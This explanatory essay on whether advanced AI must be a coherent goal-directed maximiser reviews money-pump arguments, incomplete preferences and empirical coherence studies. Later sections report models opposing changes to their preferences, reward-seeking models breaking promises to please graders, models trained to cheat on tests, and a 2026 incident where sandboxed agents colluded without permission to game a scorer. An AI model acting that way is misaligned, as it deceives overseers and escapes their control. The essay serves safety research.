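The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for the axioms in 2022, but his arguments for the three axioms other than completeness all assume completeness. His argument for continuity is also weaker than a true money pump. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay one cent to avoid a 10% risk of some harm, and also one cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. Spending money this way may be strange, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

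### An agent that can't decide and doesn't lose

An agent that has to choose between two options may still have no preference between them, and Thornley distinguishes two ways this can happen. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one will make you prefer it. But if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not make you prefer the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates the completeness axiom, which allows only preference or indifference.

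Such an agent seems easy to exploit. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers the album in exchange for both. The agent has no preference, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album. If the agent accepts again, it has the egg back but has lost the dollar.

But the agent can avoid this by following a rule never to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It turned down the egg with the dollar, so it now refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. By its own standards it is no worse off, because it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley shows that the rule protects the agent against every money pump for completeness. The rule also never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason back from later choices to earlier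 ones.

One commenter found a case where following the rule is a mistake. An agent turns down a safe prize for a better-looking lottery ticket, and the ticket loses. If someone then offers it a slightly smaller safe prize, the agent should accept, but the rule forbids this. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since its earlier choice.

Much of the comment thread concerns the title. Several readers objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is plainly a coherence theorem. Thornley doesn't mind what people call it, because he thinks coherence theorems don't support the conclusion about AI under any definition by which they exist.

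Other objections were more substantial. Charlie Steiner pointed out that an agent that remembers its choices and sticks to them will look from the outside as if it has complete preferences. Thornley accepts that this would happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but says it might take a very long time or never happen. Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem himself. He said that whenever an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped the money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. Under Thornley's rule, however, the agent does have a reason to object. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent with incomplete preferences. He compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley replied that we can treat a rock as indifferent between everything,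 which makes its preferences complete, and that an agent with incomplete preferences can be as powerful as you like.

His examples are abstract, but another commenter suggested more realistic ones. A system might learn to imitate human values, including the gaps in them. Developers might also train a system to do nothing whenever a situation is unlike those in its training.

Thornley now concedes that there may be reason to expect advanced AI systems to have transitive preferences, because an agent without them can lose money on trades it doesn't foresee. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears and pears to quinces, but has a preferential gap between apples and quinces. Offered an apple or a quince, it might take the quince. If it then pays a cent to swap the quince for a pear and another to swap the pear for an apple, it ends up two cents poorer than if it had taken the apple at the start.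 The refusal rule would block these trades, but only by making the agent turn down things it prefers to what it has. An agent that knew which trades were coming would take the apple immediately, but an AI system in the real world often won't know.

A final group of commenters thought the point minor, because an agent with a gap in its preferences is almost the same as a maximiser. That is true of an agent with one trivial gap, but an agent can have any number of them. Thornley mainly argues that if developers did build a powerful agent with incomplete preferences, the threat of exploitation would not necessarily turn it into an expected utility maximiser eventually, and he seems to be right. This could be useful for safety, because an agent with a gap between being shut down today and being shut down tomorrow has no reason to give anything up to change the date.

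How developers collect training data may matter more here than money pumps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who provide preference data generally have to pick one of two answers and can't call them incomparable. A system trained on their choices could therefore learn a complete ranking that the people don't have.

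### Which losses are worth avoiding

The second premise, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, also has problems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that acting as an expected utility maximiser can take a lot of resources and brings only limited benefits.

Satisfying the axioms has limited benefits because an exploitable preference does no harm until someone exploits it. That person has to know about the preference, want to take advantage of it and have the right goods to trade. Someone that motivated could also lie to the system, threaten it or use better information against it, and the axioms don't protect against any of these. People are mostly exploited in these ways, and very rarely through a cycle of trades.

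Developers who work on removing a system's inconsistencies have less time for other improvements, such as making it better at spotting fraud. Full consistency may also take an impossible amount of computation. With ten possible actions at each of 30 steps, there are 10^30 sequences to compare. Fixing an inconsistency can even look bad to the system that has it. Suppose an AI with the circular fruit preferences designs a successor that is consistent and prefers apples to quinces. The successor will pay to swap quinces for apples, but its designer prefers quinces to apples.

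Companies show that organisations can tolerate some inconsistency even under heavy competition. A board of three that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences, as in the fruit example. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards have long voted this way without anyone exploiting the cycle to take all their money.

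Bales concludes that competitive pressure will probably push advanced AI towards behaving like an expected utility maximiser, mainly in situations that it faces often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. An AI that deals with millions of customers has good reason to stop them from exploiting inconsistencies in its pricing. It has much less reason to remove an inconsistency that would matter only if someone offered it a choice between two distant galaxies.

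### Every behaviour maximises something

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion might not tell us anything. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that we can describe any behaviour at all as maximising expected utility. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. As with the man who stays in bed after his alarm, one explanation that always fits is that it wants to do exactly what it does. If its history is everything that has happened so far, its utility function is then:

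U(history, action) = 1 if the robot would take that action after that history, and 0 if not

The robot is a perfect expected utility maximiser because it gets the highest possible score at every moment, yet it has no plans and no use for power. An agent that always picks the option whose name begins with "A" also counts as a perfect expected utility maximiser.

Whether an agent maximises expected utility depends on what counts as an outcome, so this is compatible with Thornley's claim that some agents don't. If outcomes are pieces of fruit, the agent that swaps in circles isn't a maximiser, and it loses money. If outcomes are entire histories, it may prefer a history with three swaps, and then it has lost nothing it cares about. The argument therefore predicts behaviour only on the first reading, where it depends on doubtful premises. On the second, its conclusion is true of everything, including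 the twitching robot.

Shah adds that the usual warnings about utility maximisers are about systems with goals in the ordinary sense. For example, the warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic holds only if the mistake concerns something important and the system works hard to change the world. A function that wrongly gives a point to one history in which somebody stubs a toe is also slightly wrong, but nothing terrible follows.

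Researchers can make the idea informative again by restricting the utility functions they allow. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, count behaviour as more goal-directed when it is nearly optimal for earning rewards available in only a few situations, which often requires planning ahead. They tested this measure mainly in small artificial environments. Knowing a system's utility function may still not be enough to predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers a system that maximises utility only approximately. An observer can rule out one of its options only if some other option is better by a clear margin under every world model the system might have.

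### How much pressure is left

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. She argues that a system's coherence depends on what happens inside it as well as on what it does. She imagines two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying a chat, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

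Suppose an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wanted a good membership and a low price, and weighed them differently each time, it has a reason to change.

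Grace describes three ways that pressure toward coherence could act on a system. The system may correct its own inconsistencies, its makers may correct them, or more coherent systems may outcompete it. She expects the result to look more goal-directed, because inconsistency wastes effort. For example, a company that rotates between three chief executives with different priorities will spend much of its time undoing its own work. A system that corrects its inconsistencies will probably become a less wasteful version of itself, and is very unlikely to end up with the goal of performing one exact series of twitches.

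She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans haven't become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts, a system will make itself coherent only if it can detect the inconsistency, has enough to lose from it, sees that loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Developers are in a better position than evolution was, since they can look for harmful mistakes and retrain the system within weeks. But they will correct the mistakes that harm them or their customers, which may leave many others in place.

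In a comment on Grace's post, Richard Ngo objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to have the inner preferences she describes. He compared utility to a video game character's health points, which are related to something real. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver by maximizing health points would make little progress. Shah largely agreed with Grace that coherence could turn weak goals into stronger ones. He had meant to challenge an earlier step, from "this system is intelligent" to "this system has goals", which no theorem supports.

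### Developers have their own reasons to build agents

The best argument for expecting goal-directed AI is that developers are trying to build it and customers will pay for it. This argument doesn't depend on any of these theorems, and Shah's post explicitly leaves the possibility open.

The main method of training agents is reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward and so "encodes an objective explicitly" (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). When the reward depends on the final result, training penalises wasted effort, including going round in circles. A system whose utility function rewarded twitching would do very badly in such training. Shah later wrote that he had become more inclined to expect goal-directed systems because he now thought this kind of training was a more likely route to advanced AI, though he didn't think it was certain to produce such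 systems.

Long tasks make consistency valuable. Suppose a company asks an AI system to move its customer records to a new database. The job takes 40 steps, and a single step that doesn't serve the goal ruins it. If each step serves the goal 98% of the time, and failures are independent, the system succeeds 45% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 96% of the time. A customer will pay much more for the second system, and developers can test for the difference.

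This is strong evidence that developers will build systems that pursue goals steadily within a task, but weaker evidence that a system will have one goal that lasts from task to task. The customer wants the records moved on budget by Friday and doesn't need the system to keep pursuing that goal afterward. Training might still produce a more general aim, such as getting a high score on whatever task comes next, because a system with that aim would do well on all of them. The theorems don't help us predict which kind of goal training will produce.

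### Services, tools and groups of agents

In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services instead of a single superintelligent agent. Each service would do a limited job, such as translating a document, designing a part or helping to develop another AI system. Together they could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, though none would have a goal for the world as a whole. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this as an example of reasoning from economics instead of utility theory, since services may spread faster than agents if customers find them more useful.

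The same economic reasoning can also favour agents. A company might well buy a service such as "run our supply chain for a year", and a system that provides it has to plan, adapt and pursue a result for months. So Drexler's picture depends on customers continuing to buy limited jobs and connect the results themselves, when they may prefer to pay an AI to do that.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend tools that are coherent only locally, pursuing one aim within a task and having no preference about which task they are doing. They show that giving a system a different reward for each task isn't enough. If a system earns 10 points for an easy request and 2 for a hard one, and maximizes its total, it has an incentive to steer users towards easy requests. To avoid this, they would give the system a preferential gap between different sequences of tasks, so that it aims to do each task well but has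 no preference about which one comes next. This uses the kind of incomplete preferences that Thornley defends, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to build them into large systems.

They also wrote that most existing AI systems were best thought of as tools. This was a fair description of route planners and image classifiers in 2024, but it fits AI systems less well now that developers sell agents to do long tasks independently.

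A third possibility is that a group of AI systems will have general ability even though none of its members does. One might write software, another might negotiate and a third might check their work. Even if each member consistently pursued its own goal, the group might not pursue any goal consistently, just as Alice, Bob and Carol each have consistent rankings but their board's preferences form a cycle. Such a group would be harder to describe as wanting something. It might also be harder to correct, because developers could test every member and still miss a problem that arises only when they work together.

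Other writers still assume a single system but define an agent differently. *Math for AI safety* describes an "active predictor" alongside the utility maximiser. This idea, from the study of perception, is of an agent that acts to make the world match its predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, its ability to act in the world and how strongly it pursues goals. It argues that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way people fear, and proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it.

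### What depends on the assumption

One way to check whether a prediction depends on there being one agent with one goal is to restate it for a collection of services or a group of agents with different aims.

| Prediction | Without one agent that has one lasting goal |
|---|---|
| An AI will resist every attempt to change its goal | Much weaker, since a system whose aims end with each task has little to protect |
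| A small mistake in specifying the goal will cause a catastrophe | Weaker, unless the mistake affects many systems or a very ambitious task |
| AI systems will jointly take over | Needs a separate reason for different systems to cooperate against people |
| Criminals or governments will use AI to do great harm | Unchanged, because the people supply the goal |
| AI will greatly speed up AI research | Mostly unchanged, because services can do research |
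| People will gradually lose control of the economy to competing AI systems | Unchanged, because competition doesn't require a shared goal |

Carlsmith's six premises also hold in part without the assumption of one agent with one goal. His definition requires systems to plan using a model of the world, which they can do without satisfying any of the four axioms. But his fourth and fifth premises, about systems seeking power and then disempowering humanity, are harder to defend if those systems have different, short-lived aims. The power-seeking theorems assume agents that choose optimally or nearly optimally, so applying them to a loose collection of services would require new arguments.

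Reassuring predictions also depend on assumptions about agency. Someone who says "these systems are only tools, so they won't seek power" assumes that developers will keep building tools when customers want agents. Someone who argues that AI is too inconsistent to be dangerous assumes that a system must satisfy the axioms to be dangerous. But a company whose board prefers A to B, B to C and C to A breaks the transitivity axiom, and it can still spend years fighting a law that threatens its profits. Satisfying the axioms doesn't make a system dangerous either, since the twitching robot maximises its utility function perfectly and is no threat to anyone.

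## Measuring whether present systems act like one agent

Researchers can test how far present AI systems behave like one agent with one goal. Their results seem to conflict, partly because people use the word "coherence" for at least three different properties. Suppose a travel agency uses an AI system to book trips:

- *Preferences that fit together.* If the system chooses trains over buses and buses over planes, it also chooses trains over planes.
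- *Errors that repeat.* If it books the wrong date for a customer, it books the same wrong date every time the agency reruns the request.
- *Sustained work toward an end.* If an airline owes the customer a refund, the system keeps pursuing it through a week of unanswered emails.

A system can have any of these properties without the others, and they matter for different predictions. A calculator with a faulty key gives the same wrong answer every time but isn't pursuing anything. The booking system might pursue the refund for a week and make a different mistake in every email.

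| Property | Predictions it bears on |
|---|---|
| Preferences that fit together | People will be able to predict a system's choices in new cases from a single ranking of outcomes |
| Errors that repeat | Failures will look like accidents, or like the same mistake made everywhere at once |
| Sustained work toward an end | A system will carry out long plans that its developers didn't intend, or keep one aim from task to task |

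### Fitting a ranking to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models make choices like those of an agent with a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which event they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The team repeated the questions with the options in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

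They then looked for a set of scores that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for some inconsistency:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the two averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. If the averages are 3 apart, it should do so 99.9% of the time.

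Such scores matched the choices of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, like those of the agent that kept swapping fruit. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as an expected utility maximiser would.

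Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models were more opposed to having their preferences changed in future. People who cite the paper as alarming should also mention that larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

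These are statements about outcomes, and a model that answers "A" has done nothing to bring A about. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the scores predict more than answers to A-or-B questions, but the models were still only answering questions.

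Forced choices also can't reveal a preferential gap, because a model that couldn't choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would still have to answer "A" or "B". The team treated larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but acknowledged that decisive answers could still be arbitrary. A more demanding test is to make one option slightly better and see whether the choice changes as it should.

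### Making an option slightly better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did this with some of the same statements. For each statement, they built a "ladder" with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above it. For example, a ladder about press freedom might run from a country where newspapers may print only official news to one where they may investigate anyone, including the president.

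Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people flagged 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each step was a real improvement and tried to put the seven versions in the right order. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

The researchers compared every version on each ladder with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair. A model should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one. If it chooses the seven versions, from worst to best, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% of the time, it fails the test because of the drop from 50% to 48%. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model took 3,000 of these tests. The table gives the percentage it passed, with and without "reasoning" (working through the question before answering).

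| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Scores didn't clearly rise with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger standard model both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small, much older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones might make them more consistent, but they haven't tested this. Reasoning raised scores a lot for all three GPT-5.4 models and slightly for two of the others, but lowered GLM-4.5's score.

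Every model tested on direct comparisons between two versions from the same ladder chose the better one more than 90% of the time. A model's preferences might therefore form a cycle, in which it prefers version 5 to version 4, version 4 to an outside statement, and the outside statement to version 5.

This needn't contradict the earlier finding that cycles are rare. Three outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 will often be far apart in value, so a model can rank them without much precision. Neighbouring versions on a ladder are close in value, so small inconsistencies show up. Both results would make sense if large models ranked very different outcomes fairly consistently but were unreliable about fine distinctions.

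The test is also strict, because a drop at any of the six steps counts as a failure. If drops at different steps were independent, a model could get 91.5% of the steps right and still pass only 58.6% of the time. Even the 25.3% score would mean getting about 80% of the steps right. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. For about 95% of ladders, knowing which version a model was looking at helped predict choices the researchers had held back.

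In another way, the test is too easy. A model that chooses all seven versions equally often passes, because its rate never drops. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its average rates hardly changed from the worst version to the best. Only 58% of its results showed a statistically clear upward trend, the lowest share of any model. For GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning raised the pass rate by 20 points but cut the share of results with a clear trend from 82% to 70%. The other two GPT-5.4 models showed the same pattern. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from models responding less to the improvements. A flat result can still be correct, since an outside statement can be so good that no version should beat it.

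The failures were concentrated in certain subjects. With reasoning on, models passed an average of 89% of the time on statements about life and species, but only 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues think models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from. Or the steps on those ladders may have been smaller. In either case, someone who fits a utility function to a model's choices about saving lives shouldn't expect it to predict the model's choices about religion as precisely.

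### Errors that scatter

The second kind of coherence is about mistakes. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked a small group of scientists he knew to help test his "hot mess theory", that more intelligent things behave less coherently. A few of them listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and organisations. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well each entity's behaviour fits a single, consistent set of goals. *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that the entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

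The people ranking coherence often disagreed, so they may have understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that a clever animal might seem incoherent only because people can't follow its plans. A less coherent system can still be more effective. If its abilities grow tenfold while the share it applies consistently falls by half, it gets five times as much done. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* gives the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees but can do far more.

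Hägele, Gema and colleagues, with Sohl-Dickstein, then measured how AI models' errors vary. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. It ranges from 0%, when the errors are perfectly consistent, to 100%, when they have no consistent direction. Suppose the right answer to a question is A. If a model answers C every time, its error is all bias. If another model answers B, C and D equally often, much of its error is variance.

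The team generally asked each model every question at least 30 times. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were all available by summer 2025 and are well behind today's best systems. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model wants to survive. For the repairs, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed.

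On all of these tasks, error-incoherence was higher where models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. This could be because models reason longer about harder questions, so the team also split attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. Errors in the longer half were much more scattered, although accuracy was about the same. But when the team used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling, and the length itself may not increase error-incoherence.

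Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors tended to be more scattered on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to copy the steps of an optimiser, a program that moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and they reduced bias faster than variance. The team interprets this as a sign that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

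### A rising percentage of a shrinking error

Because error-incoherence is a ratio, it can rise while a system gets better in every respect. Here is an invented example:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| Variance | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Total error | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Error-incoherence | 20% | 90% |

The larger model has a fifth of the smaller one's error and is slightly less variable. Its error-incoherence is 90%, compared with 20% for the smaller model, only because it has almost eliminated the consistent mistakes. The higher percentage could be misread as a sign that the larger model is much more erratic.

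The percentage also depends on how people use the model. Averaging several answers to the same question divides the variance by the number of answers but leaves the bias unchanged. If the larger model's users averaged 32 answers, its variance would fall from 0.009 to about 0.0003 and its error-incoherence from 90% to 22%. The researchers confirmed this effect with o4-mini, using groups of up to 32 answers. They point out that averaging is often impractical when a system acts in the world, because actions such as sending an email often can't be undone.

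### The dispute over the word "incoherent"

The first version of the paper called this measure "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* mainly objects that readers would take the word in its ordinary sense. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, but that is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a goal people opposed. A rock would count as extremely coherent. One commenter thought the "Hot Mess" paper had given a mathematical quantity the name of a human trait and then drawn conclusions about the trait.

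The post also disputes the claim about size. In most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. With the Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell as size increased on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The post also objects to the optimiser experiment because the small networks' consistent errors came from a lack of ability, whereas the worry about misaligned AI is that a very able system will consistently do something other than what was intended.

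One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the name had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The author suggested that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and listed two other kinds of coherence that the team hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single attempt resemble each other.

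The team then changed the term to "error-incoherence". The revised blog post for *The Hot Mess of AI* says that the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is "inconsistent" and that the link with longer reasoning is the most robust finding. But the revised abstract still concludes that future AIs are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal", a conclusion the experiments don't support well.

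One problem is that a system can pursue a fixed goal and still fail in many different ways. A chess program tries to win every game, but its losses don't all look alike. If we measured only the final positions of the games it lost, we would find a lot of variance and might wrongly conclude that it had no fixed goal.

The measure is also poorly suited to detecting scheming, because a schemer would do well on its developers' tests and so make few errors of either kind. It also needs a known right answer, and *The Hot Mess of AI* acknowledges that hidden goals are hard to study this way. Someone who gave scheming a 25% chance before reading the paper should therefore give it about the same chance afterwards.

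The results are more useful for predicting ordinary failures. A company that uses AI for long software repairs should expect different attempts to go wrong in different ways, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. If errors were mostly bias, repeating the job would waste money, and every company using the same model would have the same fault at the same time.

The paper also allows for one kind of consistent failure. As models become more capable, both their variance and their failures to learn the training objective may shrink towards zero. If developers rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted, the remaining errors would come from that difference and would be consistent. Researchers who study reward-seeking look for aims that would produce such errors.

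### Testing for an aim that carries over between tasks

Reinforcement learning might give a system an aim that carries over from task to task, such as satisfying the automated grader that scores its work. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to detect in ordinary use, because a reward-seeking model and one that shares its developers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

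*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

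The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model might not believe them or might recognise the test. In one such case, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

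| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even though the documents described leaders who wanted the opposite. The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding evaluations that mostly involved harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, with no grader involved, the models' behaviour changed much less during training. So the models hadn't simply become more sensitive to documents about what people want.

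In a separate experiment, the team trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to cheat on software tests. This raised the model's average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points, including in situations unrelated to the training.

This is much better evidence about goals than a record of mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't infer what an agent wants from its behaviour alone, but these researchers could change one of the model's beliefs and see which actions changed with it. The evidence also supports part of the case for expecting goals that last across tasks. If a model keeps promises mainly when it thinks a grader wants it to, we can infer little from its good behaviour in tests about what it will do when nobody is grading.

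The experiment doesn't show why a model seeks its grader's approval. It might value approval for its own sake or, if it is a schemer, only as a means to another goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and both would score highly on their test, so the claim that reward-seeking makes scheming more likely needs further argument. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations, and the o3 results come from models without the safety training that developers normally add before release.

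Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This counts against assuming that any model trained this way will become a reward-seeker, though one failed attempt on a different model doesn't refute the result for o3.

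The variety of the training tasks may explain part of the difference. If a developer spreads 1,000 rounds of training evenly over 10 kinds of task, a habit that works for only one kind can earn reward in at most 100 rounds. If the same 1,000 rounds are spread over 500 kinds, the limit is two. But a habit of working out what the grader will reward can help in all 1,000 rounds, however many kinds of task there are.

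*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a simple mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking that is very rare at the start can become dominant by the end if training is varied enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks.

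These theories address the same question as the counting arguments for scheming, but without assuming that training picks goals at random. Their predictions depend on how common a trait is at the start and how much each stage of training increases it. Researchers can measure both in existing models, so they can test the predictions. For example, if more varied training repeatedly failed to increase reward-seeking, this explanation would become less likely.

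### When many agents work together

Reward-seeking experiments show that a model can have the same aim in many tasks, but they don't show how long it will work towards that aim or whether other systems will help it. An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on both. About 1,200 AI agents were taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents communicated without permission and cooperated for days to get the evaluation's scoring system to accept cheating.

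Many agents worked together, over a sustained period, toward an end that the developers didn't intend. This weakens any reassuring prediction that depends on present systems being too erratic to pursue such an end for long, or on separate agents being unable to cooperate. Individual agents could still have made many scattered errors. In a large group, one agent's mistake may not matter if others find something that works and share it.

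The incident is weaker evidence that the agents had a lasting goal of their own. They were all in the same evaluation, so they had a common reason to find out how to score well. The incident doesn't show that systems doing different jobs for different companies would cooperate against people, as a prediction of a joint takeover requires. *The Hot Mess of AI* predicts that erratic failures will be common, but it also warns that cheating for reward is a serious problem, and the incident fits that warning.

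People learned about this case because it went wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents cooperate this way. To find out why they do, researchers could run similar evaluations in a secure setting, vary whether the agents share a scoring system, and see whether they still cooperate when helping each other no longer improves their scores.

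## Choosing a base rate or a growth curve, and checking it against the record

People use history to estimate when much more capable AI systems will arrive, or how often a new technology ends in disaster, because they can't learn either from experiments on present systems. They find out how often something similar has happened before, or they fit a growth curve to past progress and extend it. They have to decide what counts as similar or what shape the curve has, and that decision often affects the forecast more than the data do.

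### Which past cases to count

A reference class is the set of past cases compared with a new case, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. If 30 of a city's last 40 large building projects finished late, the base rate is 75%, a sensible starting estimate for the next one. Suppose the next project is a tunnel, and the city's four previous tunnels all finished late. Those tunnels are a closer match, but four cases are too few to show whether the true rate is nearer 70% or 100%.

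The candidates for AI have much less in common. Someone who wants a base rate for human extinction caused by AI could use any of these classes:

- Inventions that people feared would end humanity. None has, so the base rate is zero, although if one had, nobody would be left to count it.
- Species that had to live alongside a much more intelligent one. Many large animals died out after humans arrived.
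- Technologies that changed the whole economy, such as electricity, which *AI as Normal Technology* uses to predict slow adoption. These killed people in accidents but never came close to killing everyone.

A forecaster choosing between human-caused extinctions and electricity as a reference class can ask what caused the outcome in the past cases. Humans wiped out large animals by hunting them and taking their land, so those extinctions are relevant only if AI systems would compete with people for something. Electricity can't make plans, so its record is a poor guide to systems that can. Either choice therefore depends on an assumption about whether AI systems will act like agents.

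### Seventy years without success

An event that has never happened has a base rate of zero, but it can still happen, as powered flight did in 1903. The rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives an estimate above zero. It treats each period as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, it assigns equal probability to every value of that chance between 0 and 1, which is the principle of indifference again.

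After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a (*n*+1)/(*n*+2) chance of failing too. To find the chance that the next *m* trials all fail, multiply:

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

Nearly everything cancels, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of a first success within those *m* trials:

P(success in the next m trials) = m/(n+m+1)

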